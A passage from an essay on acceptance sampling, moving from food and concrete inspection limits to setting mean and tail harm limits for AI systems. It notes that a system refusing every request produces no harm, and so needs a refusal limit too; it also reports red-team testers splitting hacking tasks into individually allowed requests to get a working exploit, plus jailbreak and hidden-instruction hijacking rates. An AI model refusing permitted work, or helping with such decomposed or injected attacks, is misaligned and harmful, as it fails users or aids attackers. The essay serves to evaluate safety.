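| True average per 100 grams | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumped (*k* = 5): fails the average limit | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 15.0% | 48% |
| Clumped (*k* = 5): fails the unit limit | 0.9% | 9.7% | 32.5% | 60% |
| Clumped (*k* = 5): fails either | 0.9% | 10% | 35% | 66% |
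| Independent: fails either | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 51% |

For clumped chocolate, the unit limit causes most of the failures, and the average limit adds a few percentage points at most. The unit limit has almost no effect when fragments are independent. A manufacturer who wants to fail no more than 5% of inspections can average about 55 fragments per 100 grams if they are independent, but only about 36 if the dispersion is 5. Unevenness therefore lowers the allowable average by about 19 fragments, even though the rule contains no limit on the spread.

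The inspector also counts rodent hairs, which have their own pair of limits. If the lot averages 0.5 hairs per 100 grams, scattered independently, it passes both hair limits 96% of the time. If hairs and insect fragments are also unrelated to each other, the lot passes all the limits 0.649 × 0.961, or 62% of the time. They may be related, however, since a dirty warehouse could easily produce both. The Codex information document on sampling, published by the UN food agency FAO, warns that the producer's risk grows with the number of characteristics inspected. Its remedy is to lower the risk on each one until the total is acceptable.

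*On Some Joint Probabilities Useful in Mixed Acceptance Sampling* (Schilling and Dodge, 1966) gives a method that avoids simulation when measurements follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation. In such data, the distance from the sample average up to the largest value is independent of the average. The probability of a given average with no unit over the limit is therefore a product of two known quantities, and integrating it over the averages of interest gives the joint probability. Schilling and Dodge extended the method to samples with one or more failing units by splitting each sample into passing and failing units. This independence is a special property of the bell curve, so the method does not apply to fragment counts.

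Schilling and Dodge's *Dependent Mixed Acceptance Sampling Plans and Their Evaluation* (1967) describes plans that are more lenient than FDA's rule, which requires a lot to pass both criteria. In a mixed plan, a lot passes outright if the average of a small first sample is good enough. Otherwise, the inspector counts the defective units in that sample. If there are already too many, the lot fails; if not, the inspector draws a second sample and decides on the combined count. A mixed plan needs a smaller sample for the same protection, but accepting a lot on its average alone relies on an assumed distribution. Schilling and Dodge therefore made the criterion for the first average so strict that plausible departures from a normal distribution would make little difference.

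### Pooled samples

A laboratory can save money by mixing the subsamples and testing the mixture once. If it counts every fragment in the 600 grams, it gets the same total as before, so it can still apply the average limit. But a total of 300 could come from six subsamples with 50 fragments each or from five with 30 and one with 150. Only the second sample breaks the unit limit, and the laboratory can't tell the two samples apart after mixing.

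For the lot with a dispersion of 5, pooling cuts the failure probability from 35% to 15%, because the 20% of samples that fail only the unit limit now pass. A very low pooled result can still rule out a bad subsample, because if the total is under 90 (an average below 15), no subsample can have held 90. If the average is between 15 and 60, the pooled result can't establish whether any subsample did.

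Laboratories often test only part of the mixture, which adds a second round of sampling error. If a laboratory mixes the six subsamples perfectly and then counts the fragments in 100 grams of the mixture, its estimate of the average is still unbiased, but the lot fails the average limit about 20% of the time instead of 15%.

Some plans draw conclusions about an entire lot from one pooled test. According to FAO, this is possible for the proportion of an ingredient, such as fat in milk powder, as long as measurement error is negligible. These plans assume that the proportion follows a beta distribution, and this assumption replaces the information about spread that was lost in mixing. A tester cannot tell from the pooled result whether the assumption is wrong.

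A test that takes one output for each of many queries and counts the harmful ones pools its results in much the same way. The count estimates the mean harm rate but not the individual query harm probabilities, so the test could not distinguish System A from System B.

### Concrete, and whether the unit limit is worth having

Engineers have argued about paired limits for concrete since at least the 1980s. A supplier promises a *characteristic strength*, which no more than 5% of the concrete should fall below, and a laboratory crushes samples to check. The danger is low strength, so the unit limit is a minimum. Bajorek, Kiernia-Hnat and Skrzypczak (2012) studied the European rule of the time in *Operating characteristic curves in monitoring of strength in ready-mixed concrete*. For groups of three results, the average had to be at least 4 megapascals (MPa) above the characteristic strength,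 and no single result could be more than 4 MPa below it.

They found no general formula for the joint probability, so they simulated 100,000 samples for each curve and sorted the failures, as above, into those on the average only, on the minimum only and on both. The rule was weak. In some cases, concrete with more than 5% of its strengths below the characteristic value passed around 80% of the time. Three results are a very small sample, and applying a second limit to them adds no new measurements.

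In *Evaluation of compound compliance criteria for concrete strength*, Taerwe (1988) had already shown that the dependence between the two criteria is too strong to ignore. He also doubted that the minimum was useful, because it generally lowers the chance that good concrete passes, and does so needlessly.

The rule that Bajorek and colleagues give for 15 or more results shows what he meant. The average must exceed the characteristic strength by at least 1.48 standard deviations, and no result may be more than 4 MPa below the characteristic strength. Suppose the strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 MPa, and only 1% fall below the characteristic strength, well within the 5% allowed. With 15 results, this concrete fails the criterion on the average 0.05% of the time and the criterion on the minimum 2.0% of the time. If 10% of strengths fall below the characteristic strength,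 the concrete fails the criterion on the average 78% of the time and the criterion on the minimum 32% of the time.

Taerwe proposed two alternatives. One is to begin with an outlier test. A minimum compares each result with a fixed strength, whereas an outlier test compares it with the other results, to see whether it plausibly belongs with them. The other is a single criterion that uses the average and the spread together:

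$$\bar x_n \ge f_{ck}+\lambda s_n$$

where $\bar x_n$ is the average of *n* results, $s_n$ their standard deviation, $f_{ck}$ the characteristic strength and *λ* a number that depends on *n*. Taerwe chose *λ* so that the operating characteristic curve just touches the boundary of an "unsafe region". Bajorek and colleagues, following him, draw that boundary where the share of concrete that is too weak, multiplied by its chance of passing, equals 5%. Concrete with 10% of its strengths too low may therefore pass at most half the time, and concrete with 20% too low at most a quarter of the time. A second boundary protects the producer. Concrete with only 1% too low should fail no more than 20% of the time.

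Vereecken and Caspeele (2022), in *Development of conformity criteria for durability and its influence on service life*, applied the method to how fast salt moves through concrete, where high values are bad. They calculated that if at most 10% of the concrete should exceed the limit, the average of three samples has to be at least 1.24 sample standard deviations below it. With 15 samples, 0.96 is enough. They also looked at moving averages, which make the test stricter without extra measurements because they check every overlapping group. Six results contain four overlapping groups of three, but only two separate ones.

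The European standard now separates the two kinds of limit. *EN 206-2:2026* (2026), from the European standards committee CEN, judges conformity of strength on averages. It keeps the margins of 4 MPa for groups of three results and 1.48 standard deviations for 15 or more, and aims to keep the share of weak concrete multiplied by its chance of passing under the same 5% ceiling. The criteria for individual results have moved to a companion volume on production, which the Slovenian standards institute, SIST (2026), publishes as a national edition. According to the trade publication ForConstructionPros, the American Concrete Institute's rule uses both limits together. Every average of three consecutive tests must reach the specified strength, and for ordinary grades no single test may fall more than 500 pounds per square inch below it.

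Taerwe's objection is strongest when the results come from one well-behaved distribution, because the average and spread already predict how many weak results to expect and a separate minimum mostly adds false alarms. The objection is weaker when the danger is a different kind of event, such as a truckload with far too much water in it. It does not apply to clumped chocolate, where the unit limit causes most of the failures and the failures reflect a real feature of the lot.

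### The dispute over zero-tolerance limits

A unit limit that fails the whole lot on one bad result is called a *zero-tolerance* limit. In *Zero-Tolerance Criteria Do Not Assure Product Quality*, Murphy and Griffiths (2006) argued against such limits in FDA guidance for inhalers and nasal sprays, which allowed no tested dose to fall outside 75% to 125% of the amount on the label. Murphy was a consultant and Griffiths worked for the drug company Eli Lilly, so they were arguing from the producer's side, but most of their argument is arithmetic that anyone can check.

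If 0.1% of a lot's units are beyond the limit, a sample of 32 fails the lot about 3% of the time and a sample of 98 about 9% of the time. A manufacturer who tests the larger sample is therefore about three times as likely to have a good lot rejected. Yet a lot with ten times as many bad units, 1%, still passes with a sample of 98 about 37% of the time.

Murphy and Griffiths expect manufacturers to respond by testing as little as they can. The effect is worst in studies that need a lot of data, such as stability studies, which test a medicine repeatedly over its shelf life. If a stability study tests 32 units at each of eight times, a product with a constant 0.1% of units beyond the limit has a 23% chance of failing at least once.

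The cure for this is to let the acceptance number rise with the sample. Murphy and Griffiths compare plans that all pass a lot with 5% bad units about 5% of the time, and regard a lot with 0.5% as acceptable. Their zero-tolerance plan uses 59 units. Calculating the matching plans for acceptance numbers of one and two gives:

| Units tested | Failures allowed | Passes a lot with 5% bad units | Fails a lot with 0.5% bad units |
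|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 26% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 2.5% |

The consumer has the same protection in every row. If the producer pays for about twice as many tests, the risk that a good lot is rejected falls by a factor of ten.

They also object to turning a measurement into a pass or a fail. Doses of 74% and 76% are practically the same to a patient, and the assay error may be larger than the difference, but only the first fails the batch. A dose of 40% also counts the same as one of 74%. They prefer a criterion based on the average and the standard deviation, like Taerwe's or the current test for tablets.

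Such a criterion separates good lots from bad ones more sharply, if its assumptions hold. *A Variable Sampling & Acceptance Polygon Approach for Content Uniformity*, by staff of the drug company Novartis, gives the probability of passing the 30-tablet stage of the tablet test for a given share of tablets outside 83.5% to 116.5% of the label dose, assuming doses follow a bell curve. If 2.4% are outside, the batch passes half the time. A zero-tolerance limit on the same range, also with 30 tablets, would pass it 48% of the time, so the two tests are about equally strict at that level. But if only 0.6% are outside, the tablet test fails the batch 5% of the time and the zero-tolerance limit fails it 17% of the time.

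Supporters of zero tolerance see it as a safety net, or as a threat that keeps manufacturers careful. Murphy and Griffiths reply that no sample can show a batch to be free of bad units, and that people who believe otherwise may neglect prevention. They give three answers to the threat argument. First, a result that depends so much on luck is a poor incentive, which is a fair point when bad units are rare. Second, manufacturers under threat will do just enough to avoid punishment, but this is equally true of a limit on the average, so it is no reason to prefer one limit over another. Third, pharmacopoeia tests are mainly meant to ensure that a product meets a set standard, so any improvement in quality has to come from elsewhere.

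A better defence is that some single failures are unacceptable whatever they imply about the rest of the lot. FAO notes that zero-failure plans are common for dangerous bacteria and foreign matter. In its example, a customer will refuse any product in which foreign matter has been found, so the inspector tests 98 samples and accepts the lot only if all are clean. This plan has a 95% chance of rejecting a lot in which 3% of items are contaminated.

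This defence is weaker than it seems, because if every such unit is unacceptable, so are the ones that nobody finds. A lot of 10,000 with 1% of units beyond the limit contains 100 of them, yet it passes the same sample of 98 more than a third of the time. Ensuring that no such unit reaches a customer requires either inspecting every unit or using a process that cannot make them. If testing destroys the unit, only the second is possible.

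Testers can destroy a bad unit and look for its cause without rejecting the rest of the lot. The usual reason to reject the other 9,999 units as well is that the bad one is evidence about them. This evidence is weaker the more often sound lots contain bad units. Suppose 1% of lots come from a broken process in which 5% of units are bad, and the rest come from a sound process. If the sound process makes one bad unit in a million, a lot that fails a zero-tolerance test of 98 units has a 99% chance of being from the broken process. If the sound process makes one in 1,000, that chance is only 10%.

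A zero-tolerance limit therefore makes sense for glass in a jar, which a working factory almost never produces, but much less sense for a dose of 74%, which it will produce now and then. For chocolate, it again depends on how much the fragments clump. In a lot averaging 50, a subsample of 90 is an ordinary event if the dispersion is 5, but if the fragments are independent, it is so improbable that finding one is strong evidence of something wrong.

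The defence has some force against the complaint about larger samples. If the aim is to find every bad unit, a test that finds more of them is working as intended, and the problem is letting the producer choose how many to test. A regulator can remove the temptation to test fewer units by fixing the sample size in advance, but only in compliance tests, not in the voluntary studies that Murphy and Griffiths worry about. Schilling and Dodge also pointed out that an inspector who rejects a lot for a defective unit can show the producer that unit, which is harder to dispute than an average.

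## Setting the limits for an AI system

Someone testing an AI system first has to decide what counts as harmful, how many grades of severity to use, what to count, and whose queries the average covers. A chocolate inspector doesn't have to make the equivalent decisions about what an insect fragment is or which shipment to sample. The same AI system can look ten times safer under one set of choices than under another.

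### What counts as harmful

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 defines a response as harmless if it does not help with the harm the user asked for. Anthropic grades strictly to see a wider range of failures. In one test about illegal drugs, the model refused to give an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. Many such responses discouraged drug use, but the graders flagged them for their practical detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead evaluates whether the response and any actions the model took break OpenAI's policies.

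A strict definition of harmful output helps find faults, but the limit has to use the same definition as the test. Suppose a developer will tolerate 100 outputs a day that could hurt someone, and only one in five of the outputs its judge flags could do so. The matching limit is 500 flagged outputs a day. A limit of 100 flagged outputs would be five times stricter than the developer intended.

A system that refuses every request produces no harmful outputs, so anyone who sets a limit on harmful responses should also set one on refusals of reasonable requests. For this reason, Anthropic also measures how often the model refuses reasonable requests on sensitive subjects. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model before the user's first message), Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.33% of harmful requests and refused none of the reasonable ones. With the system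 prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, it gave harmful responses to 0.47% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of reasonable ones.

### How many severity classes

Suppose a system produces 100 harmful outputs a day over 10 million queries. Of these, 99 are mild, such as insults, and one is severe, such as working instructions for a poison. An update cuts the mild outputs to 80 and raises the severe ones to 10. The mean harm rate improves because the total falls to 90, but the system now produces ten times as many severe outputs.

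The overall rate of unwanted outcomes can fall while some kinds become more common. In OpenAI's tests on simulated office work, GPT-6 Astra caused some kind of unwanted outcome 3.4% of the time. When OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, this fell to 3.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. But data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruptions from zero to 0.3%. Those rises may be due to chance, but the overall figure would not show them either way.

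One remedy is to weight outputs by severity. If a severe output counts as much as 1,000 mild ones, the update raises the daily score from 1,099 to 10,080, which exceeds any sensible limit. However, the weight is hard to defend, and a weighted limit still lets a developer offset an extra poison recipe with 1,000 fewer insults. Compliance is also hard to check, because the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes a severe output.

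A separate limit for severe outputs avoids these problems. It has to be much lower than the limit for mild outputs, because people tolerate far fewer severe ones. If a system handles 10 million queries a day and its developer will accept one severe output every 100 days, the limit is 1 in a billion queries. Other industries set limits that low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

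Each extra class adds a test that a good system could fail, a problem FAO warned about when testing food lots. Anthropic's harmful requests cover 16 policy areas. If each area had its own limit with a 5% producer's risk, and the results were independent, a model that was good in all 16 would fail at least one limit 56% of the time. Two or three classes with clearly different tolerances are easier to defend than 16. The tester can still report results for all 16 areas and investigate the poor ones without failing the system.

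### What to count

Harmful behavior can be counted per output, query, conversation or user, and the choice of unit can greatly change the score. For long simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. If every conversation had 20 messages from the model and exactly one was bad, OpenAI's method would give 95% and Anthropic's would give 0%.

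A limit on one unit, such as outputs, can't be converted into a limit on another, such as conversations, without knowing how the harm clusters. If 1 output in 100,000 is harmful and each conversation has 10 outputs, there is on average 1 harmful output per 10,000 conversations. If harmful outputs occur one to a conversation, 1 conversation in 10,000 is affected. If they occur five to a conversation, only 1 in 50,000 is affected, but those conversations are much worse.

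Harmful outputs can also be concentrated among a few users. Suppose the 10 million daily queries come from 2 million people who ask five each, and that over a year they receive 36,500 harmful outputs. If these are spread evenly, about 1.8% of users receive at least one. But if they all go to 1,000 people with the same troubling preoccupation, each person receives about 36. A developer worried about the second case needs a tail limit with the user as the unit.

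Some harms don't show up in single outputs. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, split several hacking tasks into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. In four of these sessions, the testers got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well on their own. Either way, the count of forbidden outputs in those sessions would have been zero. Similarly, for biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about one response getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

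For ordinary harms, such as dangerous medical advice, outputs and queries are the only units needed. The mean limit can count outputs, since the daily total is what matters there. The tail limit has to count queries, since a tail limit on outputs would only repeat the mean limit. The examples below use these two units.

### Whose traffic

The mean harm rate weights each query by how often people ask it. Most published rates are instead averages over test sets, which testers fill with difficult cases. OpenAI builds its main safety benchmark around conversations its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Fable 5.1's rate of 0.47% is also an average, taken only over harmful requests.

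To turn such a figure into a mean harm rate, the tester needs to know what share of traffic resembles the test set. Suppose one query in 1,000 does, and the rest never produce harm. The mean harm rate is then 0.47 in 100,000 on claude.ai and 5.33 in 100,000 for the model without a system prompt. Under a limit of 1 in 100,000, only claude.ai passes. If three queries in 1,000 resemble the test set, both fail. The result here depends far more on the guess about traffic than on Anthropic's stated margin of error, which is 0.08 percentage points on claude.ai.

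Averaging over all traffic can also hide a high rate of harmful outputs in one group. If 1% of queries come from teenagers and all 100 of the day's harmful outputs go to them, their rate is 1 in 1,000, while the overall rate is still 1 in 100,000. OpenAI tests responses to users under 18 separately, against stricter rules. Koessler and colleagues mention a precedent in the US oil and gas industry, where facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools and hospitals.

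OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* explains that the company measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. This is a sensible choice for a mean limit, but a model that behaves worse when it reasons for longer could pass such a test and still produce too many harmful outputs for people who use the higher settings.

### From a tolerated number to a mean limit

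With those choices made, the mean limit is a division:

$$\frac{\text{tolerated harmful outputs per day}}{\text{queries per day}}=\frac{100}{10{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

A developer can derive the limit of 100 harmful outputs a day from the number of injuries it will accept. If one harmful output in 3,000 leads to an injury, and the developer will accept one injury a month, the system may produce 3,000 harmful outputs a month, or about 100 a day. The one in 3,000 is likely to be a rough guess, but writing it down lets critics challenge it, and the developer can improve it by following up reported cases.

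If traffic doubles to 20 million queries a day, the developer can keep the total at 100 harmful outputs a day by halving the limit to 1 in 200,000, or keep the rate at 1 in 100,000 and accept 200 a day. The case for keeping the rate is that the benefits have presumably doubled as well, and each user is as safe per query as before. Aviation's limit per flight-hour works this way. The case for keeping the total is that the public as a whole would otherwise suffer twice as many injuries. It is best to decide in advance, since a growing company will find the argument for keeping the rate very attractive.

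The limit also depends on which part of the system the tester measures. If a filter catches 90% of harmful outputs before users see them, the model behind it can produce 1,000 a day, or 1 in 10,000, and the whole system will still meet the limit. This only works if the filter catches 90% of this particular model's harmful outputs. A model and a filter trained on the same examples may miss the same things, so OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. The figures above for Fable 5.1 come from tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so they should be compared with a limit for the model rather than one for the whole system.

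### When a tail limit adds anything

A mean limit already restricts the tail. If a share *s* of queries each have a harm probability of at least *t*, those queries alone contribute at least *s* × *t* to the mean harm rate. The rest cannot contribute less than zero, so *s* × *t* cannot exceed the mean harm rate *h*. This is *Markov's inequality*:

$$s \le \frac{h}{t}$$

With a mean harm rate of 1 in 100,000, at most 0.00001 / 0.01, or one query in 1,000, can have a harm probability of 1% or more. Other levels work the same way:

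| Query harm probability | Largest share of queries at or above it | Queries per day, out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

A tail limit has no effect beyond the mean limit unless it is stricter than the values in this table. For example, every system that meets the mean limit also meets a tail limit that allows at most one query in 500 to have a harm probability of 1% or more. The same is true of a limit of one in 1,000, which System B just meets, with one query in 1,000 at exactly 1%. System B fails a tail limit of one in 100,000 because it has 100 times too many such queries, while System A passes because it has none.

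The tail limit cannot replace the mean limit. A system could meet the tail limit even if nearly every query had a harm probability just under 1%, and it would then produce about 100,000 harmful outputs a day, 1,000 times the tolerated number. Likewise, the chocolate rule's unit limit alone would pass chocolate in which every unit tested just under that limit.

The level of 1% should be based on how often people repeat a query. At 1%, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful output. Keeping that chance down to 10% requires a level of about 0.1%. The allowed share of queries above that level should be based on how many people the developer is willing to expose to them. A share of one in 100,000 allows at most 100 such queries among the day's 10 million.

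A system can pass both limits even if some queries always produce a harmful output. In System C, one query in 100,000 always does and the rest never do. Its mean harm rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, and exactly one query in 100,000 has a harm probability of 1% or more, so it passes both limits. The tail limit treats harm probabilities of 1% and 100% alike. A developer who wants to rule out System C can add a second tail limit at a higher level, as the packaging rule does with T and 2T. For example, the second limit could allow at most one query in a million to have a harm probability of 50% or more. The mean limit alone would allow one in 50,000, so the second tail limit has an effect.

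Neither tail limit offers much protection against deliberate attack. Both weight queries by how often people ask them, so a trick that nobody has invented yet gets no weight. A unit limit is the natural rule for attackers. OpenAI measures something close to this in one of its tests of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. An automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Like FDA's limit of 90 fragments, this sets a definite standard only if the number of attempts is fixed.

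How often a tail limit would change the verdict on real systems is an open question. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, using three AI models as judges, two of which were among the 11. It proposes admitting a model only if its average harm score over the worst 5% of prompts (its conditional value at risk) is below a set tolerance, whatever its overall average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower overall average than Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.449 against 0.463, but a higher tail score, 3.78 against 3.50. A tolerance of 3.6 would therefore admit Gemini 1.5 Pro and reject Claude 3.5 Sonnet, despite Claude's better average.

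Ranking the 11 models by their tails instead of their averages swaps only this neighbouring pair. Abhishek and colleagues report more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar averages, but their published scores contain no such pair. For those models and prompts, a mean limit would have led to nearly the same decisions as a tail limit. The study also scored how bad each response was, so it provides little evidence about the probability that a query produces a harmful response. Jones and colleagues' finding that a few queries often account for much of the risk is better evidence that tail limits are worth having.

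### Where the number should come from

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power derive limits from tolerated harm, as above. Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue for doing the same with advanced AI. A limit set beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable. It also ties the company's decisions to what society cares about and leaves open which safety measures to use.

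They also acknowledge that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and that a limit on the estimate gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Someone must also weigh harms against benefits and costs, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to do this. They recommend defining tolerated risks, using them to help set *capability thresholds* (levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards), and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

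The objection that estimates are unreliable is strong for a catastrophe that has never happened, but much weaker for bad medical advice that a system gives 100 times a day, because a developer can count those cases.

A second approach compares the system with another one. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, does this in AILuminate. As MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains, the reference combines the two best-scoring models from a pool of open-weight systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters. (Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, and 15 billion parameters is small by current standards.) The grades depend on the percentage of responses that violate the benchmark's standard:

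| Grade | Violating responses | If the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | Over 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Under 1% |
| Excellent | Under 0.1%, whatever the reference | Under 0.1% |

Relative grading doesn't require agreement on how much harm is tolerable or what share of traffic the prompts represent. A buyer can also see from the grade whether better systems are available. But the grade depends on how other systems perform. If the reference rate of harmful outputs falls from 2% to 1%, an unchanged system at 2% drops from Good to Fair. And if every available system is dangerous, one of them will still be graded Good. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that MLCommons lists the relative grading as a limitation.

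Comparing a system with a reference doesn't cancel the judge's mistakes either. Suppose the system truly violates the standard in 0.2% of responses and the reference in 2%, which puts the system well within Very Good. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, the measured rates are about 2.2% and 4.0%, so the system's grade falls to Good, and no system could reach Excellent with such a judge.

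Developers usually choose their own previous model as the reference. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses was 5.33%, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. That is 1.7 times as high, which would be Fair on AILuminate's scale with Fable 5 as the reference. On claude.ai the two were almost equal, at 0.47% and 0.46%. Comparing each release with the last is a good way to notice problems, but it allows a slow decline. If the rate rises by 20% in each of five releases in a row, a change small enough to dismiss each time, it ends up 2.5 times as high as it started.

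The third approach is to set the limit at what a test can establish. A limit nobody can check gives no protection, and a developer who adopts one may assume that the system complies. Under this approach, however, small tests produce loose limits. If a thousand sampled outputs are all clean, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is no more than about 0.3%. At 10 million queries a day, that allows 30,000 harmful outputs daily, 300 times the number in the example. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean outputs, which is a lot but feasible. The severe limit of 1 in a billion would take 3 billion.

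A developer should base the limits for both mild and severe harms on how much harm is tolerable, and decide how to enforce them based on what can be measured. The developer can test the limit for mild harms directly, but the evidence for severe harms has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of whether the model is capable of the harm and how well each safeguard works. Comparing the model with the previous one is also useful in both cases. If a test can't show that the model meets the limit, the honest course is to publish both the limit and the weaker figure that the test supports, rather than loosen the limit to match.

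### What developers, benchmark bodies and regulators state

The published measures are mostly averages, and few of them come with a number that the system has to meet:

| Measure | What it describes | Limit given with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single requests | Average over harmful prompts | None |
| Anthropic, conversations | Average over conversations, by risk area | None |
| OpenAI, difficult conversations from past use | Average over test cases, by category | None, though OpenAI mentions a "safety bar" |
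| OpenAI, repeated jailbreak attempts | Worst result in a set number of attempts | None |
| MLCommons, AILuminate | Average over responses | Grade boundaries, including 0.1% for the top grade |

AILuminate comes closest to a mean limit. MLCommons also grades each type of hazard separately, so a bad score on weapons can remain visible despite a good one on defamation. The hazards listed in *AILuminate*, the benchmark's technical report, range from violent crimes to specialised advice on health or money. Each grade is still an average within its hazard, and the benchmark has no tail limit. Its 0.1% limit is stricter than it looks beside 1 in 100,000, because its prompts concentrate on hazards. If 1% of real queries resembled those prompts and the rest were harmless, the two limits would be equivalent.

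OpenAI comes closest to a mean harm rate with severity classes in a test based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled more than 54,000 of their tasks and graded any misbehaviour by severity. Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its staff's tasks differ from the public's. In biology, it also scores severe requests separately from *dual-use* ones, which have both harmful and legitimate purposes. Astra scored 0.998 for safety on severe requests and 0.970 on dual-use ones.

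With outside testers from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI also measured how often hidden instructions in web pages, files and other material could hijack the model. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed averaged 8.5% across scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because this is an average, it could describe either a model with a 0.6% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario or one that always fails in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others. Only a tail limit over scenarios would distinguish these cases.

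Both companies released newer models in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted how readily its new models refuse high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks slip. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he notes that some of Anthropic's harmlessness rates slipped too. He finds it odd that Anthropic allowed this but isn't worried, because most of the rates are still very high. With a published limit, readers could check whether the new rates were acceptable instead of relying on his judgement or Anthropic's.

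The firmest limits that developers publish are capability thresholds, which restrict neither an average nor a tail. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as having reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and responded with stronger safeguards. Anthropic has a similar series of levels for biology, and a numerical one for research, which asks whether its models speed up its own AI progress by a factor of two. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate of 1.88 for this factor, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and objects that Anthropic could not confidently say it was below two. Whether such a result passes depends on who has to prove what. If the developer has to show that the factor is below two, it fails, and if a critic has to show that it is above two, it passes. A limit on harmful outputs needs the same decision, in the form of a stated consumer's risk. (Anthropic announced the day after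 the release that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models.)

So far, governments have asked companies to set thresholds more than they have set their own. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out the levels at which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues note that the commitment lets companies define those levels by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the system. They also quote Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, on codes of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires measures against the most serious risks to be proportionate and to take account of "their severity and probability". The quoted wording gives no figure for an average or a tail. Anthropic describes its compliance with the EU code, and with California's law on advanced AI, in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance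 Framework.

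## Checking the mean harm rate from a sample

The mean limit in the running example is 1 in 100,000, which comes from tolerating 100 harmful outputs in 10 million queries a day. The simplest way to check it is to draw queries at random from the log of real traffic, take one output for each, and count the outputs that the judge labels harmful.

Drawing random log entries weights queries by traffic automatically, because a question asked 1,000 times a day has 1,000 entries. The tester should therefore leave duplicates in. Removing them would give that question the same weight as one asked only once.

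If query *i* makes up a share $t_i$ of the traffic and has a harm probability of $q_i$, the chance that one draw gives a harmful output is

$$h=\sum_i t_i q_i$$

which is the mean harm rate. Every draw has this same chance, so the number of harmful outputs follows the binomial distribution, just like the number of failing units in a pass/fail plan.

### The rule of three

The chance of finding no harmful output in *n* draws is $(1-h)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest harm rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

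$$(1-h)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of samples of *n* outputs would be clean. Statisticians call this bound the *rule of three*. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, it requires 300,000 clean outputs, or 299,572 without the rounding. Kaur (2026) gives the unrounded figure in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

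Public test sets are much smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, so finding no failures on it supports an upper bound on the harm rate of only 1 in 701, about 140 times the limit here. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Two thousand runs of each version typically showed no failures, and measuring the two rates took a few hundred thousand runs.

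The usual error bars don't help when a sample contains no harmful outputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a test score with a margin of 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a proportion *p* is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This margin is zero when *p* is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) raises this objection for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It applies equally to 300,000 outputs when harm is this rare, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of harmful outputs, and a system exactly at the limit produces about three.

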